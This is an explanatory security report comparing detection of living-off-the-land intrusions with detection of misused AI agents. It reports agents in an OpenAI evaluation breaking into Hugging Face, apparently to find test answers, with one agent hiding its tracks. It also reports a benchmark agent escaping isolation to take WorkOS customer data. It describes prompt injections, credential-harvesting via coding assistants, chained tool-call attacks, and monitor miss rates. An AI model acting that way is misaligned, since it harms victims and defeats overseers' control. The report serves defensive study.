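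Defenders face the same difficulty that CISA's red teams exploited with PsExec. If a company raises an alert whenever an AI application does something unusual, its analysts may get too many alerts, but if it trusts the application because IT approved it, an intruder can work through it unseen. Elastic advises companies to keep an inventory of approved AI applications and judge each one by what it does.

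An endpoint log of the keychain theft would show the AI application as the program that started the command. The log might look the same if the assistant had followed an instruction hidden in the infrastructure document, which would make the incident case 3, or if a developer had asked for help with a forgotten password. An investigator would need the assistant's record of the conversation to tell which had happened.

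An earlier incident, in August 2025, had many more victims. Attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The added code prompted AI coding assistants on developers' machines to search for files that might hold passwords and keys, then uploaded the results to public pages under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The npm registry, which distributes Nx, removed the tampered versions within hours. The attackers had written the chain of steps in advance and left only the search to the assistant.

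In a third example, the model did nothing. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes attacks on cryptocurrency companies that Google attributes to a suspected North Korean group. The attackers changed the settings of Claude Code so that it downloaded a backdoor whenever its user started it. They also named their stolen-access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, presumably so that administrators would take them for part of an approved product. Defenders know both tricks from ordinary intrusions, and the LOTL guide's advice to watch configuration files for unauthorised changes would apply directly to the changed settings.

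Intruders also steal the use of AI services. Google's consultants responded to several break-ins in 2026 in which attackers used language models through victims' cloud accounts and ran up charges. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. This abuse resembles LOTL because every request used a valid credential and a service that the victim had chosen, but the bill should make prolonged abuse fairly easy to notice.

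Two papers go further than these incidents, but both are demonstrations with no victims. In the demonstration by Oesch and colleagues, the local model wrote code that quietly deleted files from a collection of training data. The model helped with ordinary-looking subtasks, but it refused an openly malicious request until the researchers gave it a false reason for asking. An intruder also can't know in advance whether a victim has a model installed, or which one. Oesch and colleagues therefore suggest that companies treat a model's willingness to refuse as a security feature when they choose what to install.

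*Living off the Local Model* tested a more common target, the small Gemini model that Google includes in its Chrome browser. The researchers gave it a simulated theft in which it had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, find the file that contained a private key and copy that file to a folder. The model succeeded in 60% of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a checklist. They conclude that it is an unreliable planner but can reliably carry out a plan that someone else supplies.

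So the attacker would still do the chaining in this version of case 2, as in an ordinary LOTL intrusion. The model's work created no network traffic for a company to monitor. Windows Defender flagged one version of the researchers' script because it resembled a known attack kit, but missed a smaller version. Defenders would have to notice the files being opened or use Chrome's company-wide setting to disable the browser's model.

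### Agents misled by a stranger's text

The best-known findings in case 3 also come from researchers. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found a similar problem in the AI agents of ServiceNow, whose products handle internal IT and support requests. Under the default settings, a user with few privileges could leave instructions in a record. When a colleague with more privileges later had an agent process that record, the agent could recruit a more capable agent to copy or change data, and both acted with the colleague's authority. Both agents were confused deputies in Hardy's sense,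 and the logs would show each step as an authorised action by a real employee. ServiceNow said the agents were working as designed and updated its documentation.

Both findings show that a serious attack on a widely used product was possible, but neither involved a known victim. The same is true of Bargury's Copilot demonstrations and Cato's support-ticket research.

There is better evidence that attackers are trying. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported prompt injections on live websites, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026). Their aims ranged from forced payments to data theft, and Unit 42 catalogued 22 ways of embedding them in a page. The first confirmed case of this technique against an AI system that reviews advertisements dates from December 2025. But finding an instruction on a web page doesn't establish that an agent obeyed it. An ad-review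 system also has a much simpler job than the support agent. It only needs to approve or reject, so an attacker can succeed by getting one wrong answer from it, without a chain of tools.

Attackers may have easier options. GitGuardian, which searches code for exposed passwords and keys, counted 28.65 million new ones on public GitHub pages in 2025. About 64% of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked four years later. Someone who can log in with a leaked key has little reason to spend a day persuading a support agent. That could change as companies give agents access to more data or get better at cancelling leaked keys.

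Another possibility is that these attacks happen unrecognised. Most reports on cases 1 and 2 come from firms that learn about intrusions from computers, networks and cloud accounts. The main evidence of the support-ticket theft would be in the harness's tool-call log, which an outside investigator may never see. A company that found its customer records on sale might look for a stolen password first. For both reasons, the shortage of known victims is weak evidence that case 3 is rare.

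### Agents that broke in without an attacker

The largest case 4 incident began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had told them to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

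SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes the break-in as a search for the answers to the test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Under either explanation, the agents broke in to complete an assigned task. SlashGear also reports that an agent tried to cover its tracks, and that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI (August 2026) states in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI controlled the test in which the agents were running. Elastic later found signs of automation in the traces, such as repeated commands a few seconds apart and an exploit followed by a basic coding error. These signs are much like the traces of ARTEX, so Hugging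 Face could more easily tell that the attack was automated than whether anyone had intended it.

The second incident involved ARTEX itself. In November WorkOS, which provides login software to other companies, confirmed that a security researcher's agent had entered one of its internal sales applications and taken customer data. The researcher was running a benchmark, and WorkOS described the intrusion as unintended. The agent had left its isolated environment and found the application, which was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for software development. The application did not limit how much data a single user could extract.

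WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the activity. The researcher came forward and deleted the data, and nothing in Help Net Security's account suggests that the company would otherwise have found out soon. WorkOS has since blocked internet access to its internal tools, changed the credentials of connected services and begun testing its own systems with ARTEX.

For the two victims, these incidents were close to case 1, because an outside agent broke in. The usual measures against intruders could have helped, whatever the agent's purpose. Only the organisations running the agents faced the problem specific to case 4, which was noticing that a legitimate task had led to a crime. The LOTL precedent is little help to them, since their agents had valid reasons to be attacking something. Limiting which outside systems the agents could reach would have been more useful, if the limit had held.

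Both incidents also differ from the earlier example of a support agent that deletes records its own company needs. After such an accident, the company has no intruder to report and may treat it as a software fault.

### What the incident reports leave out

The published record depends on which attacks people notice. The WorkOS case might never have entered it without an honest researcher, and Google would have known less about exploit_agent if its owner had secured the server. Noisy agents are probably overrepresented for the same reason. A slow agent that used one stolen account and the victim's own programs could pass for an administrator, and an investigator who found it might be unable to tell that a model had chosen the commands.

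Victim counts are uncertain even for well-documented campaigns. The FBI writes that a breach of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores backups for other companies, "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning customers' separate cloud environments. According to Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's findings, the attackers attempted to sign in to more than 2,250, which sounds much less serious. CrowdStrike's nine confirmed organisations and Unit 42's three are minimums, since an investigator can usually confirm a break-in only where it has data.

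Security companies also choose which incidents to publish and how to group them. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents since July 2026, including an attack that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed in August. It groups attackers' use of AI with systems that escaped containment, which puts cases 1 and 4 together even though they call for different responses from whoever runs the agent. Tenable identifies weak login systems as the common way in and says its own product can find them. This may well be true, but a company that sold protection against prompt injection would probably have picked other incidents.

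These reports start from known attacks, so they can't show how often harmless activity looks the same. ARTEX's 27 events in 23 seconds would be strange for a person, but an administrator's script or a backup program can work as fast. Elastic's keychain incident likewise doesn't show how often AI assistants access saved passwords in normal use. If Claude Code or ChatGPT almost never does so on a company's computers, one such event deserves an immediate investigation, but if developers ask for it fifty times a day, an alert on every event would make the intruder's hard to pick out. A company can only find out which is true by counting normal use on its own machines before an attack.

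## How well misuse of trusted system tools has been detected

Researchers have done some of this counting for Windows system tools and tested how well software can detect misuse. The case for copying the older defences for agents depends on whether those defences worked, and the evidence is mixed. Detection has improved a great deal in laboratory tests and at one very large company, but intruders on other networks have often worked unnoticed, sometimes for years.

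### How often malware and ordinary software use LOTL

In 2021, Barr-Smith and colleagues published the largest count of Windows program files that use living-off-the-land (LOTL) techniques. They gathered 31,805,549 files, almost all of them malware, and obtained about 16 million reports on the files' behavior from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files and runs many of them in a sandbox. Each report lists the programs and commands that a file started. The researchers removed traces that came from the sandbox itself and counted a file as using LOTL if it ran at least one trusted system or administration program with arguments.

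On average, 9.41% of ordinary criminal malware used living-off-the-land (LOTL) techniques, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across the collections. The share was 26.26% for malware from more sophisticated groups, many of them linked to states, and 2.05% for benign programs. Most malware families seldom used LOTL techniques, but a minority used them in nearly every sample.

Both malicious and benign software used trusted programs most often to run other code. Malware was more likely to use system tools to explore the machine, set itself up to run again later and change Windows settings, so detection rules could look for these behaviors. Fewer than 2% of the uses relied on an unintended side effect of a program, so the programs seldom had a flaw to fix.

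### What antivirus products caught

Barr-Smith and colleagues also tested ten popular antivirus products on up-to-date Windows 10 machines. In each test, a trusted system program ran code that let the researchers control the machine remotely. They tried six such programs against each product, for a total of 60 tests. In the first round, the products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. Two products caught two each and the other eight caught none.

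The researchers gave every vendor evidence of the gaps and more than 90 days' notice before publication. When they repeated the same tests nine months later, the products detected 25 of 60 attempts. Three products now caught all six attempts against them, and two still caught none.

The researchers then altered the hidden code in the 25 attempts that the products had blocked, but left the system program's command unchanged. The altered code ran in 19 of them, so at most six of the original 60 attempts failed in both forms. The vendors had mostly used the old signature method of recognising the researchers' code, rather than detecting the misuse of the trusted program. Some vendors explained that rules against the misuse would raise too many false alarms.

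The test covered products for individual users and is several years old, so it is weak evidence about the EDR software that companies buy today. Barr-Smith and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank products, because a product's behaviour depends on its settings.

### Why most alerts on LOTL would be false

The vendors' worry about false alarms follows from the base rate, the share of all observed events that are attacks. In Barr-Smith and colleagues' figures, malware is about 4.6 times as likely as benign software to use LOTL (9.41% against 2.05%). For a rough calculation, suppose that one in every 1,000 programs on a company's computers is malicious, and that the company raises an alert whenever a program uses LOTL. At those rates, a million programs would divide as follows.

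| | Programs | Programs that use LOTL |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 94 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 20,480 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,574 |

Only 94 of the 20,574 alerts, or about 0.46%, would be genuine. That is 4.6 times the 0.1% chance that a given program was malicious before the alert, but it is still small. With the higher rate for sophisticated groups, the chance rises only to about 1.3%. The company would also get no alert for the 906 malicious programs that never use LOTL.

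Half of the alerts would be genuine only if at most about one harmless program in 10,600 triggered them, compared with roughly one in 49 in the study. Combining signs would also improve the odds. If a program showed three independent signs, each 4.6 times as common in malware as in harmless programs, the chance that it was malicious would reach almost 9%. This is the main statistical argument for looking at context and sequences. But real signs are rarely independent, because an administrator who does one unusual thing tends to do several.

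The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the sandbox figures can't be used to estimate the real rate. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted each file once, however many computers it runs on. Their benign samples were all software, so the samples exclude administrators' typed commands and scheduled scripts. The study also left out human intruders, whose commands the researchers considered too hard to measure on a representative scale. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, so the researchers describe their malware figures as a lower bound. The odds on a real network also differ from machine to machine, which the joint guide's advice on baselines reflects.

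### Software that reads command lines

A command line is the text that starts a program, including its arguments. Hand-written rules search that text for known patterns. Since about 2021, researchers have instead trained classifiers on labelled examples to learn which combinations of words suggest an attack.

In an early study, *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021), Ongun, Tian and colleagues at Microsoft and Northeastern University tested a classifier on commands involving five Windows programs, using records from Microsoft's endpoint detection and response product. Security experts had labelled 1,987 commands, 454 of them harmless. On average, the classifier detected 96% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones.

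That test set was very different from ordinary traffic, because rules had already flagged every command in it as suspicious and over three-quarters were malicious. Some of the words that the classifier treated as the strongest signs of an attack were the names of products that simulate attacks, so it had partly learned to recognise security tests. When an analyst checked the classifier's verdicts on new commands, 58% were right in the first batch of 50, and 73% in the third. Ongun and colleagues expected lower scores on this check because they had chosen the most uncertain and unusual cases.

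A classifier can also do very well in tests and still overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained separate models for 16 Windows programs, and nearly all had almost perfect scores. In a virtual machine, his classifier caught all 83 malicious commands he ran, while Microsoft's Windows Defender caught eight. However, some of the 83 came from the classifier's training data, which made them easier to recognise. On a live stream of commands from many computers, the classifier produced far more false alarms than he expected. Stamp attributes this to the base rate, meaning that malicious commands are rare among all commands, and advises against letting such software raise alerts without further filtering.

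Test scores can hide missed attacks as well as false alarms. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,049 commands, with about 15 harmless ones for each malicious one. A program that called every command harmless would be right about 94% of the time on that mix. They then built a harder test from published reports on Volt Typhoon, with 50 of the group's commands and 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. A classifier based on BERT, a general-purpose language model, scored 99.29% on the original data but caught only 58% of Volt Typhoon's commands. A simpler classifier that weighs individual words scored 98.72% on the original data but caught only half of Volt Typhoon's commands.

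SENTINEL adds three parts to the language model BERT. One reads individual characters to recognise commands that an attacker has rewritten to look different. Another looks at several commands together, and the third flags commands unlike any in its training data. In its developers' test, SENTINEL caught 47 of 50 Volt Typhoon commands and wrongly flagged five of 50 harmless ones.

The table shows what the published rates would mean for a million harmless commands.

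| Detector | Test | Attacks detected | Harmless commands flagged | False alarms per million harmless commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongun and colleagues | Commands that rules had already flagged | 96% | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| BERT | Volt Typhoon | 58% | 10% | 100,000 |
| SENTINEL | Volt Typhoon | 94% | 10% | 100,000 |
| BERT | General validation data | 69.7% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| SENTINEL | General validation data | 81.8% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

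The last column probably overstates the number of false alarms for the top three rows, because the harmless commands in those tests resembled attacks more than most commands do. But even 1,000 false alarms would be a lot to investigate. If ten of the million commands were malicious, SENTINEL would find about eight, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be genuine.

The lower rows also rest on little data. The validation set had roughly 66 malicious commands and 1,000 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one false alarm, and SENTINEL's lead over BERT is eight commands. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested SENTINEL on a large organisation's data, and that 24% of the malicious commands in the Volt Typhoon test share patterns with the training data, which may inflate the result.

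Other researchers have aimed at much lower false-positive rates. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) covers one kind of attack, in which a victim's computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. The researchers tested their classifiers on enterprise-scale data at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, or ten false alarms per million harmless commands. Adding synthetic examples of attacks to the training data improved detection by 90% over the same approach without them, which doesn't mean that the classifiers caught 90% of attacks. The researchers also managed to evade classifiers that they hadn't trained to resist evasion.

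### Which program started which

Process logs record each program's parent, the program that started it. A word processor rarely has a reason to start a command-line tool, so that pairing is suspicious even when the command looks ordinary. Ongun and colleagues therefore joined each command to its parent's command and classified the combined text. One of the five programs they studied is a tool developers use to build software, and even their security experts sometimes struggled to tell malicious use of it from legitimate use.

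Knowing a command's parent program, the one that started it, is less useful for detecting misuse on the machines that matter most to an intruder. Remote-management software routinely starts command-line tools on thousands of computers, so an intruder who controls it gets a normal-looking parent for every command. Ongun and colleagues suggested adding information about whole families of processes and network traffic. They left out sequences of commands because these need more storage and processing.

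SENTINEL looks only at sequences of up to five commands within one hour. When Shoeb and colleagues removed the sequence analysis, the system's accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test fell by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points when they removed the part that reads characters. They had only 355 malicious sequences to train on, so the small effect may be due more to the shortage of examples than to sequences having little value. A one-hour window also can't connect steps that an intruder takes days or weeks apart, as Volt Typhoon did.

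Much of the improvement on that test came from simply training on rewritten versions of commands, which raised BERT's accuracy from 74% to 84%. SENTINEL's whole design added another eight points.

### Graphs that link events into a chain

A provenance graph maps activity on a computer. Each program, file and network connection is a point, and each event, such as a program writing a file, is a line between two points. An analyst who finds one suspicious point can follow the lines back to where the intrusion began. Most of the recent systems learn what a normal graph looks like and flag the parts that differ. In principle this suits living-off-the-land attacks, in which each step may look normal on its own. Barr-Smith and colleagues called provenance graphs a promising direction in 2021.

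Many of these systems have near-perfect scores on public datasets, which mostly come from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, but they have done much worse on other data. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a team that included staff of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five leading systems on data from two security services with about 15,000 users in total. They measured how reliably each system scored malicious items above harmless ones, where guessing would get 50%. The five systems averaged 61% on a real attack that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and 57% on a real theft of information, though the best result on each attack was above 92%.

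One simulated attack on a Windows machine shows the choice defenders face between finding more malicious items and raising fewer false alarms. The attack left 44 malicious items among more than 23,000 harmless ones. A system called Kairos found 42 of the 44 but also flagged 2,821 harmless items. Another system, Orthrus, raised only about three false alarms but found just one malicious item. One correct alert may be enough to start an investigation, so Orthrus could still be more useful if its alert comes in time.

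Changes in normal behaviour caused the most trouble. In one of the DARPA datasets, less than a fifth of the recorded activity was new for over 96% of programs. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and for about 20% all the activity was new. When users' habits changed often, three of the five systems flagged more than 23% of harmless items even with no attack under way. Xiao and colleagues' own fix reduced this rate from about 25% to about 10% and cut the analysts' work by two-thirds. Training a system on one computer and using it on another also made it much less accurate, so a company with thousands of different machines can't simply train it once.

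The high scores on public datasets depend partly on how researchers count. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined ThreaTrace, a system with a published precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 93.8%. The scoring method behind that figure also gives credit for malicious items within two steps of an alert. Only seven of ThreaTrace's 994 alerts concerned an item that its developers had labelled as part of the attack.

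Moon and colleagues found that the developers of four systems had used the correct answers for the test data when choosing which version of a model, or which alert threshold, to report. Removing that advantage lowered the scores of the versions they retested but did not change their ranking. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) also raises the concern that systems may score well by picking up quirks of the data collection.

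In many of the attacks in these datasets, the attackers brought their own malware, so the results don't measure the detection of LOTL in particular. A pure LOTL intrusion would probably be harder to detect, since more of its graph would consist of programs and connections that the company uses every day.

### What happened on real networks

The finding that defenders rarely detected CISA's red teams is some of the best field evidence, because testers know every step they took and can tell what the defenders missed. "Rarely" is a judgement rather than a measured rate, and the organisations CISA tests may differ from other companies. But the finding comes from real staff using real tools on live networks, conditions that none of the classifier tests reproduced.

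CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Shoeb and colleagues, citing Microsoft, write that the group evaded commercial EDR products for over 18 months. The agencies eventually found the group, so it had left some evidence.

Detection software installed during a long intrusion can also learn the attacker's activity as normal. Xiao and colleagues found that some attackers had got into a system before anyone installed it.

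The security company Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found LOTL techniques in 84% of the high-severity ones, which seems to make LOTL much easier to use as a warning sign. Bitdefender did this work while developing a product that restricts the tools these techniques rely on, so it had a commercial reason to stress how common the techniques are. The figure is still plausible, because an intruder who stays long enough to do serious damage will probably use at least one of the victim's own programs.

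The 84% is compatible with the 9.41% reported by Barr-Smith and colleagues, who counted single files, while Bitdefender counted whole incidents. An incident may involve dozens of programs and many commands typed by a person. The 84% describes how often serious attackers use trusted tools, not how often LOTL alerts are genuine. An analyst looking at an alert needs to know how often the use of a trusted tool is an attack. If a company's staff use PowerShell 10,000 times a day and an intruder uses it 20 times in a year, nearly every use is harmless, even if most attackers use PowerShell.

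### Where detection improved, and what it cost

Google has published the most detailed account of LOTL detection in daily use at a company. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs across tens of thousands of the company's machines. Deliberately loose rules first pick out anything that might be an attack, and a classifier then removes most of the false alarms. For LOTL, the rules reduce about 6 billion recorded events a day to some 2,000, and the classifier reduces those to fewer than one a day. After the system merges duplicates, analysts get about one LOTL case a week.

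Analysts can handle that workload, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system catches. Google decides in advance how many cases a day its analysts should receive and sets the classifier's threshold to match. An attack that scores just below the threshold produces no case, and nobody counts it. Momeni and colleagues tracked the precision of four of their detectors over time, but left out the LOTL detector because it was too new.

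The researchers' best evidence of improvement comes from the detector for the remote-control attacks covered in the 2024 research. They used a year of commands from Google's logs to compare a classifier trained once with one retrained daily on analysts' latest verdicts.

| Classifier | Genuine attacks flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Share of alerts that were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 43 | 107 | 29% |
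| Retrained daily | 53 | 30 | 64% |

The retrained classifier found every attack that the other one found and ten more, with less than a third as many false alarms. The comparison doesn't include attacks that both missed.

Retraining requires analysts to investigate cases and record verdicts, which can be wrong or misleading. For example, an analyst may close a case for a reason unrelated to the command that triggered it. Because the network keeps changing, Google gradually reduces the weight of each verdict to zero over 180 days, so analysts must keep recording new ones.

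Hand-written rules have a similar drawback, which Momeni and colleagues illustrate with an example. A harmless command that only checks whether a network connection is open may look almost the same as one that gives an outsider control of the machine. An engineer can prevent false alarms on the harmless command by making the rule require a few characters that only the malicious command contains, but the rule will then miss versions of the attack without those characters. Engineers have to repeat this work whenever the company's software changes.

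Some parts of building and running detectors now take less time. A language model produced 20,000 training examples for Google's detector in about 20 minutes, and classifiers trained on them did better than one trained on examples an expert had spent several days collecting. A simple model that counts short runs of words performed as well as more complicated ones, which matters when a detector has to keep up with billions of events. Ongun and colleagues found that 160 well-chosen labels could train a classifier about as well as a much larger set, which saves analysts' time.

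Few companies have Google's staff or volume of data. Momeni and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of the security teams surveyed used machine-learning tools for monitoring, and a survey in which analysts named such tools as a leading source of dissatisfaction. Most teams still depend on rules that someone has to keep adjusting, and a smaller company may have nobody assigned to adjust them.

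## How well misuse of an agent's tools can be detected

A tool-call log can include the request behind each call, so it might separate harmful chains of actions from ordinary ones better than a process log does. Researchers have tested this since 2025, mostly on small, artificial sets of sessions. The extra text helps a great deal in these tests, but false alarms are still common, and an attack that changes only the arguments of a call is easy to miss.

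### What each log records

A process log links each program to the parent that started it. A tool call has no parent program, but the harness can store the user's request, everything the model read before the call and the model's stated reason for making it. If the model was misled, its stated reason may be made up, so the text it read is better evidence of what caused the call.

The tool-call log doesn't include everything an agent does. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness can record the call an agent proposes without recording what happens next, in the programs that the call starts or at a remote service. If a coding agent runs a project's tests, the tool-call log may have one entry and the process log fifty, so a company needs both logs for such an agent. The support agent's tools connect to other services, so the process log on its machine would contain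 almost nothing about the theft of the customer records.

Ordinary logs and recovered files can also show that an attacker is using an agent of their own (case 1). *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) reports that language models tend to explain their code in comments even when the code is malicious. In JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026, the recovered scripts explained why the agent had prioritized certain databases. When an attempt to create an administrator account failed, the agent had a working fix in about 31 seconds. These signs don't help detect a prompt-injected agent, because the company's own agent writes in the same style and corrects its errors just as quickly in harmless sessions too.

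Detection depends partly on the software that analyzes the logs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared several detectors on 75 scenarios of computer activity, 51 of them anomalous. Two conventional tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, found 16 and 13 of the 51, with one false alarm between them. A Llama model from Meta found 45, with two false alarms among the 24 normal scenarios. With so few normal scenarios, the model's false-positive rate of 8.3% is a rough estimate. But the result suggests that host logs contain more evidence than conventional tools detect. Some of the gains that researchers report for agent logs may likewise come from software that understands text, and would appear on host logs too.

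### Which step gives the theft away

In the support-ticket theft, the agent reads a ticket, looks up its sender, queries other customers' records and sends those records to an address in the ticket. Which of these steps looks wrong depends on what the observer can read.

| Observer | What they can read | First step that looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with the process log | The harness running as usual | None |
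| Database administrator | Queries made with the agent's token | Step 3, if the number of records is unusual |
| Mail administrator | Sender, recipient and size of each message | Step 4, if the address or the size is unusual |
| Analyst with tool names and times only | A lookup, another lookup and a message | Possibly step 3, because of the extra lookup |
| Analyst with the whole session | The ticket, every argument and every result | Step 1 or step 3 |
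| Software that traces data | The query results and the outgoing message | Step 4 |

An analyst who reads the ticket might recognise the injected instruction at step 1. If they miss it, step 3 should still look wrong, because a stranger's ticket has led to a search for other people's records. No data has left the company at that point, so step 3 is the best place to stop the theft. The database administrator sees the same query, but can't tell whether a colleague had a good reason to ask for it.

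Software that traces data reacts only at step 4, when the records are about to go out. It can still prevent the theft if it runs inside the harness and checks the message before the harness sends it. An analyst who reviews sessions the next morning would learn what was stolen, but too late to prevent the theft.

### Tests on chains of harmless calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of California, Berkeley, is the largest test of such chains. It has 483 chains of two to six tool calls, in which every call except the last is harmless by itself. In one, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

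The test covered eight models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The simulated attacker had up to three attempts at the final call. On average, 80.0% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 91.2% by the third. The agents clearly recognised a malicious purpose and refused in fewer than 4% of cases. The newest models tested date from June 2025, so current ones may do better.

The attacker in this test is the user, for example someone with a stolen account. In a prompt injection, the agent instead reads the attacker's text in a ticket or web page. Li and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the tools and data, and wrote the earlier part of each conversation in advance. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker knew much less, 35.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded.

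The chain of harmless steps explains only part of the attack's success. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried the final goal in a single request, without the earlier steps. This worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain.

They then added defences to GPT-4.1's standing instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | Attacks that succeeded by the third |
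|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Marking the user's text to set it apart from the standing instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Listing ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarising what the user is aiming at overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first, but attackers who could try again regained nearly all of their lost success rate. ToolShield held up better, though it had learned from attacks in the same environments. Under the defences that didn't need to learn from earlier attacks, between 74.3% and 92.5% of attacks on three other models succeeded by the third attempt. Attackers who knew the exact wording of the defence succeeded less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues explain that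 these attackers tried to argue their way past the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

These results come from single runs, and a model from the same family as the simulated attacker judged them. The tests covered only attacks, so they don't show how much ordinary work each defence would have blocked.

Li and colleagues did not test software that watches the tool-call log from outside. As a substitute, they use defences that make the agent consider the whole conversation, and they conclude that reasoning about the sequence isn't enough. That conclusion may be too strong, because the agent was judging a request while also trying to fulfil it, which a separate monitor would not be doing. They cite one such monitor, MAGE, that greatly reduced the success of their recorded chains, but nobody had tested it against an attacker who adapts.

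### Judging each call

The simplest detector judges each tool call separately, before it runs. Anthropic has put one into wide use in Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives confirmation fatigue as the reason for adding an auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a fast filter checks every call and leans towards blocking, and a slower model then reconsiders the calls that the filter flags.

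gu-log (2026) lists the error rates that Anthropic measured.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its task, missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower model removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The 17% figure comes from nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be quite different.

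At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 100 harmless calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. But a wrong block creates much less work than a false EDR alert, which an analyst has to investigate. The agent can look for another way to do the task, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the user gets a permission prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. According to the same page, any effect on speed and cost should be small.

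The classifier did much worse in a stress test with ambiguous instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do and how risky its setting was. The classifier stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, missing 81.0%, and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is unclear. Anthropic says it strengthened auto mode after further testing, before making it the default on most paid plans from 14 August 2026 (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

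People may be worse than software at catching dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is direct evidence of confirmation fatigue, which PRUDENTIA did not test. The results also weaken the case for any defence that relies on a person to catch what the software lets through.

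A detector that judges each tool call separately could stop some of the chains in STAC at the last step, since deleting every archive is destructive whatever came before it. It would probably allow the email that ends the support-ticket theft, because that agent routinely sends emails.

### Judging the whole session

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers on complete sessions, including the data passed between calls. The sessions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which a call's arguments, its results or both had been falsified.

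The classifiers' performance depended mostly on the contents of the calls. When they had only the tools' names, the length of the results and a short fingerprint of the arguments, they ranked an attacked session above a harmless one only about 64% of the time. When they could read the arguments and results, they did so 89% to 97.5% of the time. A company that records only which tools an agent called, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, would therefore lose most of the advantage of an agent log.

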